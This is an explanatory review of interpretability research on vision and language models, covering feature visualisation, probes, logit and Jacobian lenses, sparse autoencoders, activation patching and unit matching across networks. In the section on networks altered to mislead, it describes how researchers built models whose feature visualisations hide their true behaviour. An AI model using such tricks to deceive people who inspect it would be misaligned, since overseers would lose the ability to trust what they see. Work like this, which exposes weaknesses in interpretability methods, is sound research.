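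Even a perfect search can produce an unhelpful image. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) repeat Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise. The optimal image may be a plain grey square, because the average value is the most probable one for each pixel, even though actual samples of noise look like television static.

### Inverting a layer

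Representation inversion starts from the activations of a whole layer and looks for images that would produce them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, write Φ(x) for a layer's activations and x₀ for the original image, and search for

x* = argmin [‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)]

The search again starts from noise and follows the gradient. If a layer kept only the sum of two pixels, it couldn't distinguish an image with pixel values (1, 3) from one with (2, 2), and the search might return either. Differences between the reconstructions therefore show what the layer discards.

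The choice of penalty also affects the resulting image. One version, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, favoured flat patches but left isolated spikes. A version that penalised large jumps more heavily removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a convolutional network kept photographically accurate information about the image, and that deeper layers discarded more. They reconstructed five different images from the 1,000 numbers just before the final class probabilities, all practically equivalent to the network. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's representations. It recovered colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the class probabilities. Some of that detail may reflect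 what the second network learned about typical photographs.

### Flattening a layer onto a page

Another way to see a whole layer is to draw each row of the representation as a point on a flat map. A popular method, t-SNE, converts the distance between inputs i and j in the layer into a similarity pᵢⱼ, which is high for close neighbours. It does the same for distances on the map to get qᵢⱼ, then moves the points to reduce

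Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

The method penalises a map heavily for separating inputs that are neighbours in the layer, but only lightly for placing distant inputs close together. The map therefore tends to preserve small neighbourhoods, while the gaps between clusters mean little. UMAP is a faster alternative with similar weaknesses. It links each input to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart.

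Some distortion is unavoidable. In a layer of 512 units, 513 inputs can all be equally far apart, but on a flat page only three can. Both methods also adjust to local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one may look equally large. The layout changes with the neighbourhood size and often with the random starting positions, so two maps of the same layer can look different. Comparing two networks by looking at their maps is therefore unreliable.

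In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues introduced activation atlases, which combine such a map with activation maximisation. They gathered activations from a very large number of images, projected them to two dimensions, divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. They then synthesised an image for each average. The resulting grid of small pictures shows at a glance what kinds of thing a layer represents. Both the projection and the penalty distort the atlas, and an average of dissimilar activations may not correspond to any real input.

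### Do the pictures help people?

If a synthetic image explains a unit, it should help a person predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), a convolutional network. Participants saw synthetic or real images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with real ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. Neither the participants' expertise nor picking channels for their clear visualisations made a significant difference.

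The test also uses photographs, which might give real photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network handles natural inputs, which seems right for most purposes. A better argument for synthetic images is that optimisation can isolate the cause of a response. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit needs.

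Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, put that claim to the test. They covered a square in one of two places in a strongly activating photograph and asked which version would still activate the unit more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a formula that suits this experiment:

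utility = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | no explanation)

Synthetic images helped participants a little: they scored 68 per cent with them and 60 per cent with no reference images, a utility of 0.08. Real photographs and the other alternatives helped almost as much, with scores of 66 to 67 per cent and utilities of about 0.06 to 0.07.

Larger networks and datasets didn't make units easier to understand either. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. When shown real examples, people scored about 80 per cent for all nine, and no network was easier to interpret than the old GoogLeNet.

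Those scores came from the easiest possible test, in which the two photographs were the most and least activating in the dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, which are rare by definition, but were much worse at judging its response to others.

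### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to their normal behaviour. They took a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, then trained a small classifier to distinguish natural photographs from synthetic images. A new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is synthetic. Activation maximisation then produces a donut, although the new unit responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph. When they did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

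Few networks will contain such a trick, but the visualisations can mislead without one. Geirhos and colleagues synthesised an image for each output class of an unaltered Inception V1 and compared the activations it caused with those of real images. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic "cat", for example, were about as dissimilar to those for real cats as the activations for photographs of other classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. This seriously weakens the claim that the images show how the network processes photographs, though the test covered only output units in one network.

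They also prove a limit on any method that shows only where a unit's activation is highest and lowest. The functions x¹⁰ and x^(1/10) both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. So even a user who knows the extremes and knows that the function always rises can't tell whether the activation for an input between them is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

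Chris Olah and colleagues, whose method most of these experiments tested, wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and later recommended combining it with real examples. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the images are useful for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They add that real examples can be manipulated too.

### Units with several meanings

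Some units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A single synthetic image may show only one of these things, and a few top examples may all show the same one.

A leading explanation is superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small models in 2022. A network may represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Four units, for example, form six pairs, so they can represent six features if each feature switches on its own pair. Every unit then responds to three features. The feature "cat" might have the activations (1, 1, 0, 0), a recognisable pattern even though neither active unit means "cat" by itself. The scheme works while features rarely appear together. If "cat" appears with the feature that uses units 3 and 4, all four units switch on, and the pattern no longer shows which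 features are present.

On this account, researchers should visualise directions, meaning particular combinations of activations across units. This is why they are interested in sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of such directions. The rotation experiment showed that units have clearer meanings than random directions, but well-chosen directions could be clearer still, so the result is compatible with this account.

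The case against units isn't settled, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that units in the feed-forward sublayers of language models are as sparse a basis as the directions from sparse autoencoders. This makes units practical for tracing how a model produces an output, but it doesn't show that each unit has a single meaning.

### Automated descriptions

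Nobody can inspect millions of units or directions by hand, so researchers now have language models describe them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Researchers then test how well the description predicts new activations and combine the scores across features.

The tests differ in difficulty and cost. In simulation, a model reads the description and predicts the activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, the model only judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that detection helped cut costs by a factor of about 150. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.

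For images, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures that need no written description. It converts a unit's top examples into vectors that represent their meaning, then calculates how clear their common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes. User studies compared these measures with human judgements.

A high score may not depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the passages in which a feature was active had been cropped so that the token where it was most active was in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the description.

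Chen had to reconstruct the marks because the stored tests didn't include them. Under a different assumption about where some of the marks fell, the rule's score dropped to 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut. On passages cut at random positions, which removed the clue, one model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore seem to carry real information, but a fuzzing score alone can't establish that.

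An accurate description also doesn't show what a unit does for the network. Chen cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that descriptions could score well in simulation but miss a unit's causal role. More worryingly, Heap and colleagues reported in 2026 that sparse autoencoders also score well on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

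## Decoding a hidden layer and intervening on it

Visualisation starts from a unit, and the researcher then works out what it responds to. In decoding, the researcher instead picks a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, and tests whether a layer's activations are enough to recover it. An intervention can then test whether the network uses the property.

### Linear probes and control tasks

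The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, and trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations h:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only W and b change during training, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new inputs. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed such probes in 2016 to follow information through a network's layers. Restricting the probe to a linear classifier matters because a powerful probe could compute the answer itself. For example, a photograph's raw pixels already contain all the information a network needs to recognise a dog, but only a second image classifier could extract it.

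A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is in the layer in a form that is easy to read, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer's two units feed a single unit with weights 2 and −1, and every photograph taken at night adds (1, 2) to the layer's activations. A probe could learn to detect this shift, but the shift changes the next unit's input by 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so nothing later in the network depends on whether it was night.

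A probe can also succeed by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by learning which word is which. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

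selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes both score 97 per cent on parts of speech, but one scores 70 per cent on random labels and the other 93, their selectivities are 27 and 4 points. The second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the layer. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. Probes that were small neural networks were about as accurate as linear probes on parts of speech, but far less selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were also slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective.

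Control tasks don't help with the night photographs, though, because a perfectly selective probe can still read a direction that has no effect on the output.

### Predicting how a layer changes

Instead of predicting a label, Lenc and Vedaldi tried to predict one representation from another. Write φ(x) for a layer's activations on image x, and gx for the same image after a change g, such as a flip or a rotation. The layer is equivariant to g if there is a map M such that, for every image,

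φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x)

If M can leave the activations unchanged, the layer is invariant to the change in the image. Some M nearly always exists, because if the layer has kept all the information in the image, one could reconstruct the image, rotate it and run it through the network again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required M to be simple, multiplication by a matrix plus a constant, and the same for all images. They also required most of the matrix's entries to be zero. When they fitted an unrestricted matrix to an older, hand-designed image representation, it had a million entries and overfitted badly. The best solution used about 0.2 per cent of those entries.

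They then tested AlexNet by feeding transformed images into its early layers, applying a learned map at one layer to undo the transformation, and letting the remaining layers classify the result. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's top guess was wrong. The figure for unaltered images was 43%.

| Map applied at | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
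| No map | 44 | 75 | 75 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 44 | 48 | 49 |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 44 | 51 | 53 |

Horizontal flips needed no correction because AlexNet had already learned approximate invariance to them. In layer 5, 255 of the 256 channels were approximately invariant to horizontal flips, compared with only 47 for vertical flips. For vertical flips and rotations, the map recovered almost all the lost accuracy in the first layer and somewhat less in each deeper one. Lenc and Vedaldi take this to mean that early layers are generic, while deeper ones hold more specialised information.

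The map's training objective also mattered. From the third layer on, a map trained to reproduce the activations matched them more closely, but one trained to keep the classifier's answers correct gave much better classification. Evidently, a small error in the activations can affect later layers much more than a large one.

A poor fit doesn't rule out equivariance, because the true relation may not be linear. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) built an exactly equivariant representation that included squared activations. Squaring a mixture of two values produces a term with their product, and no matrix applied to the separate squares can produce that term. Maps fitted to this representation left errors of about 0.7, which in practice would look like a failure of equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore used CKA, which doesn't require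 fitting a map, to compare the layer's overall arrangement of original images with its arrangement of rotated ones. The score must be perfect if the layer is equivariant through rotations or reflections of its activations, but a perfect score doesn't prove that it is.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, also measured equivariance without fitting. They rotated the image and, for each channel's new map, searched the layer for the channel whose original map, once rotated, correlated best with it. The middle layers of convolutional networks were more equivariant than those of vision transformers. Early and middle layers showed far more equivariance than invariance to rotation, so convolutional networks tend to learn rotated copies of a feature in separate channels rather than one channel that works at any angle. Training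 on randomly cropped images increased equivariance to shifts, and so did making the network smaller.

### Reading a middle layer as words

Language models have a decoder built in. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the middle layers:

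logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at some layer, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The method works best in late layers, because it assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this by multiplying h by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant before decoding. Each layer has its own matrix and constant, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

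That target is not well suited to showing how the model reaches its answer. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model presumably goes from webs to a spider and from a spider to 8. Training a lens to predict the answer favors showing "8" as early as possible and leaving out "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, used an averaged derivative instead of a trained map. For layer ℓ,

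J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a tiny change at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer, at the same token or any later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 passages of text, because the derivative on a single passage would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the concept's particular role in that passage. The average gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer.

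Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) why the derivative might work better than fitting early activations to late ones. Fitting captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including associations the model hasn't computed yet. The derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later processing, so it mostly shows what the model has already computed.

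The logit lens is a good simple baseline. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, including arithmetic, rhyming poems and text in other languages. The Jacobian lens was best at finding the step in all six, but only modestly better than the logit lens in two. The tuned lens was worst, and found almost nothing in two kinds of prompt. The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens best at every depth. In early layers, its advantage over the logit lens at this second task came entirely from its learned constant, which is the same for every input.

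The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected, and some lists make no sense. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the model itself or a flaw in the lens.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

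A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few of them:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ measures how strongly direction i is present. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions. The columns are kept at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making f tiny and the columns long.

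In the superposition example, the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) stood for "cat". A dictionary with one direction per unit needs two entries of 1 to rebuild them, which gives a penalty of 2λ. With the single direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), one entry of 1.41 is enough, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. If the pattern is common, training will therefore tend to produce a "cat" direction. The penalty also pushes the entries below their proper values, so many newer versions drop it and keep only the k largest entries. Researchers can also train one dictionary on two models to compare them.

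In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, where a good dictionary should help most. Probes on sparse autoencoder features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested both detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. Sparse autoencoders did worse at detection than the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

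These tests gave the simple methods labelled examples or a named concept, which a sparse autoencoder is supposed to do without. A sparse autoencoder may therefore still be useful for finding something nobody thought to look for, but only if its features are real discoveries about the model. A study by Thomas Heap and colleagues, first released in 2025, raises doubts about that. They found similarly high scores for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers, and the usual measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar.

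A likely reason is that even a random transformer passes along the identity of each input token. A feature that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to describe and predict, although the network has learned nothing about banks. Features from a trained model may still be meaningful, but a good interpretability score can't show that they are. These experiments should therefore include a random network as a baseline, much as probing experiments use random labels.

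### Removing, patching and adding

To see how the main interventions differ, suppose a layer has three units, and the later layers compute the score for "8" minus the score for "6" as unit 1 minus unit 2. A prompt about the animal that spins webs gives the activations (4, 1, 2), and one about the animal that lives in an anthill gives (1, 4, 3). Here is what happens to the answer to the web prompt:

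| Change | Activations | Score for "8" minus "6" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 2) | 3 | 8 |
| Set unit 1 to zero | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 6 |
| Set unit 1 to its average | (2.5, 1, 2) | 1.5 | 8 |
| Copy unit 1 from the anthill prompt | (1, 1, 2) | 0 | Tie |
| Copy unit 3 from the anthill prompt | (4, 1, 3) | 3 | 8 |
| Copy units 1 and 2 from the anthill prompt | (1, 4, 2) | −3 | 6 |
| Add 2 × (−1, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 2) | −1 | 6 |

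Ablation removes something, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an average. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the researcher subtracts (v·h)v from the activations h. Activation patching replaces activations with their values from a run on another input. The anthill prompt has a score of −3. Copying unit 1 from its run changes the original prompt's score from 3 to 0, copying units 1 and 2 changes it to −3, and copying unit 3 leaves it at 3. Unit 3 differs between the prompts, so a probe could use it to tell them apart, but it has no effect on this answer. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, usually at several strengths.

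Gurnee and colleagues used a kind of patching that needs no second prompt. It measures how much of two lens directions the activations contain, then exchanges the amounts. In the example, if "spider" is the direction of unit 1 and "ant" that of unit 2, the amounts are 4 and 1, and exchanging them gives (1, 4, 2). Real lens directions overlap, so the method puts the two directions in a matrix V and solves for the amounts c with its pseudoinverse V†:

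c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ swaps the two entries of c. Everything in h outside the two directions stays as it was.

### What the Claude experiments found

On the real web prompt, "spider" appeared in the Jacobian lens at middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, using random replacements from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

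In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to represent the spider before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" direction simply had a little "8" in it, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and finds the evidence for stored intermediate steps convincing. But on some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well, so for those prompts the direction for the intermediate concept may simply contain some of the answer.

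Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then separated the part of each vector that 25 lens directions could rebuild, which they call the J-space component, from the rest. The J-space component carried only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

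They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Performance on translation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

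Gurnee and colleagues conclude from these and other experiments that Claude has something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once, and that this is what we are conscious of. Gurnee and colleagues claim only a functional resemblance and take no position on whether the model has experiences. The evidence for wide availability is mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent together. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Most failures came where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap. Nanda accepts that there is a shared store for intermediate steps and leaves the comparison with the brain to others,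 which seems sensible for this report too.

### How an intervention can mislead

Later layers learned to process the activations that the network produces, but an intervention can give them ones it would not normally produce. In the example, setting unit 1 to zero added no information about ants, but it changed the answer to 6 because zero was lower than the unit's value for either prompt.

Patching a direction can go wrong in the same way even when both inputs are ordinary, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed in 2023. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for one input and −1 for another, but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 controls the output, but is 0 for both inputs. The activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the output is 0 either way. If we patch the first input with the second along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the components along it are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch subtracts (1,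 1) and gives (0, −1). The output moves to −1 because the patch has activated unit 2, which is 0 for both inputs, but the result makes it look as if the direction carries the difference between the inputs to the output.

An intervention can also understate a component's contribution. Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy a name into the answer, and that when they disabled these heads, other heads partly compensated. If one head adds 4 to a score and a backup adds 3 once the first is disabled, the score falls by only 1, so a researcher who looked only at the output would estimate the first head's contribution as 1 instead of 4.

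Later layers can also restore a concept. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated their swap of the larger, non-J-space remainder while holding the concept's lens directions at their original values in the layers they studied. The swap's success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of its effect had come from the concept re-entering the J-space.

Nanda points out that a lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so removing it removes only part of the concept. Pushing harder along the lens direction compensates for this but also amplifies the error in the direction. A push of the same size in a random direction is a useful control because it shows how much of the change is just general damage to the model.

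### When decoding and intervention disagree

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's hidden representations. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The swap therefore changed the model's answers in only some tasks, even though the lens had shown the language's name about equally often in all of them.

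Decoding can also miss information the network uses. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have kept some count of the characters. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. An empty readout from one decoder is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the information.

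In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues had found a more general mismatch in BERT, an early transformer language model. How accurately a probe could read a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations did not predict how much removing that property worsened the model's word predictions.

A well-controlled probe shows that a layer contains some information in a form the probe can read. An intervention that changes the output as predicted shows that the output depends on what was changed, at least for those inputs. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because it may have changed the wrong direction or another part of the network may have compensated. If the same probe works on two networks, they may still use the property differently, or only one may use it at all. Interventions that have the same effect in both networks are better evidence that they use it similarly,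 but these still test one variable at a time. Causal abstraction goes further by checking whether a set of interventions has the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts.

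## Matching units and features between networks

The simplest way to compare two networks is to take each unit in one and look for its counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues did this in 2015 with four AlexNet-style networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

### Correlating single units

They ran the whole ImageNet validation set through each network and recorded every unit's activations. For each pair of units in the same layer of two networks, they then computed the correlation

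corr(u, v) = E[(u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ)] / (σᵤσᵥ)

where μ is a unit's average activation and σ its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences in scale, which can be large. In the second layer, for example, one network's most active unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the others averaged about 27.

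Greedy matching pairs each unit in the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, so several units can have the same match. One-to-one matching uses every unit once and maximizes the total correlation. In the first layer, the best greedy matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. For most of the well-matched units, both methods gave the same match.

Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

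Matches were weaker in the later layers, and weakest on average in the fourth. The prediction errors in this table come from a second experiment, described below.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Error, unrestricted linear prediction | Error, sparse linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
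| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two units' activations. The results were much the same, with seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

### Same information, different units

A poor match doesn't show that a network lacks the other's information. Suppose one network has two units, a and b, that vary independently and have equal variance. The other network has units c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. The correlations are:

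| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| b | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Each unit's best match in the other network accounts for only half of its variance (0.71² = 0.5), so no unit has a close counterpart. But the two layers contain the same information, since a = (c + d)/√2 and b = (c − d)/√2. In the terms of the first section, their columns span the same subspace. If the second network mixed 16 independent units evenly instead of two, every correlation would drop to 0.25 in magnitude, but no information would be lost.

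To allow for such mixtures, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from all the units in the same layer of another. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. In the example, the map would need only two nonzero weights to predict c perfectly.

In the first two layers, the sparse maps in the table were nearly as accurate as the unrestricted ones. The sparse map for the second layer used an average of 2.5 units per prediction. A slightly stronger penalty in the first layer gave an average of 4.7 units and raised the error to 0.235. Many of the units without a single counterpart therefore correspond to a small group in the other network.

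From the third layer on, even the unrestricted maps predicted poorly. Their errors were close to the 0.48 to 0.52 found under the strongest penalty, where a map presumably predicts almost nothing. Poor training may explain part of this, because in the fifth layer the sparse map had a lower error than the unrestricted one, which could have used the same weights. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the representations differ or the training found a bad map.

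Their last method matched groups of units in one network with groups in the other. It linked correlated units within and between the networks, then divided them into clusters. One cluster contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Other clusters contained units from only one network.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, gave group matching an exact definition. Write z_x for the column of activations of unit x. A set X of units in one network matches a set Y in the other if, for every x in X,

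dist(z_x, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The distance is whatever remains of z_x after the best linear combination of the units in Y, and ε sets how much may remain. In the example, {a, b} and {c, d} match perfectly, but a and c alone match only if ε is at least 0.71.

To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the units in both layers, removes any that the remaining units in the other layer can't reproduce closely enough, and repeats until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of units that remain. Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several convolutional designs, and found very low scores in most convolutional layers and scores of almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, but even those had hardly any small groups that matched.

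The score is very strict, so this is weaker evidence against shared representations than it looks. Suppose the second network in the example had only unit c. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm removes a and b because c can't reproduce either of them, and then removes c because no units are left to reproduce it. The score is zero, even though c is an exact combination of a and b. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned completely different representations or whether subspace matching was the wrong measure.

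### Does it matter which directions the units use?

If a network worked equally well after any rotation of its activations, there would be no reason to expect its units to match those of another network. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They applied a random rotation to a layer's values before the ReLU, froze the layer, and retrained everything after it. Accuracy fell significantly. When they did this to one layer after another, accuracy fell by a similar amount to when those layers were left with random weights.

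Later layers can't undo the rotation because it comes before the ReLU. Suppose two inputs give a layer the values (1, 2) and (0.5, 2.5), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating them into their normalised sum and difference gives (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, −1.41). The ReLU turns both into (2.12, 0), so every later layer produces the same output for the two inputs.

The directions of the units therefore matter, but separately trained networks can still learn different ones. Brown and colleagues found the best one-to-one matching between the units of pairs of ResNet-20 networks and measured how closely the matched units varied together. The result hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones.

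Other researchers had found more encouraging results in wide networks. After reordering one network's units to match another's, they could average the two networks' weights with little loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues showed that averaging works better in wider networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. Wide networks' tolerance to noise therefore explains much of the effect.

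Units in the later layers of two networks match much better when the networks share their early layers. Brown and colleagues found this in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer by copying the first two blocks of one network into another, freezing them and training the rest from a new random start. A network's early layers seem to influence which of many workable sets of directions the later layers adopt.

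### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons were universal, meaning they consistently had counterparts in the other models that activated on the same inputs.

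These few neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a small number of families. Gurnee and colleagues used the neurons' weights to identify several roles that recur across the models. Some neurons switch off attention heads, some change how uncertain the model is about the next token, and others raise or lower the probability that the next token belongs to a particular set.

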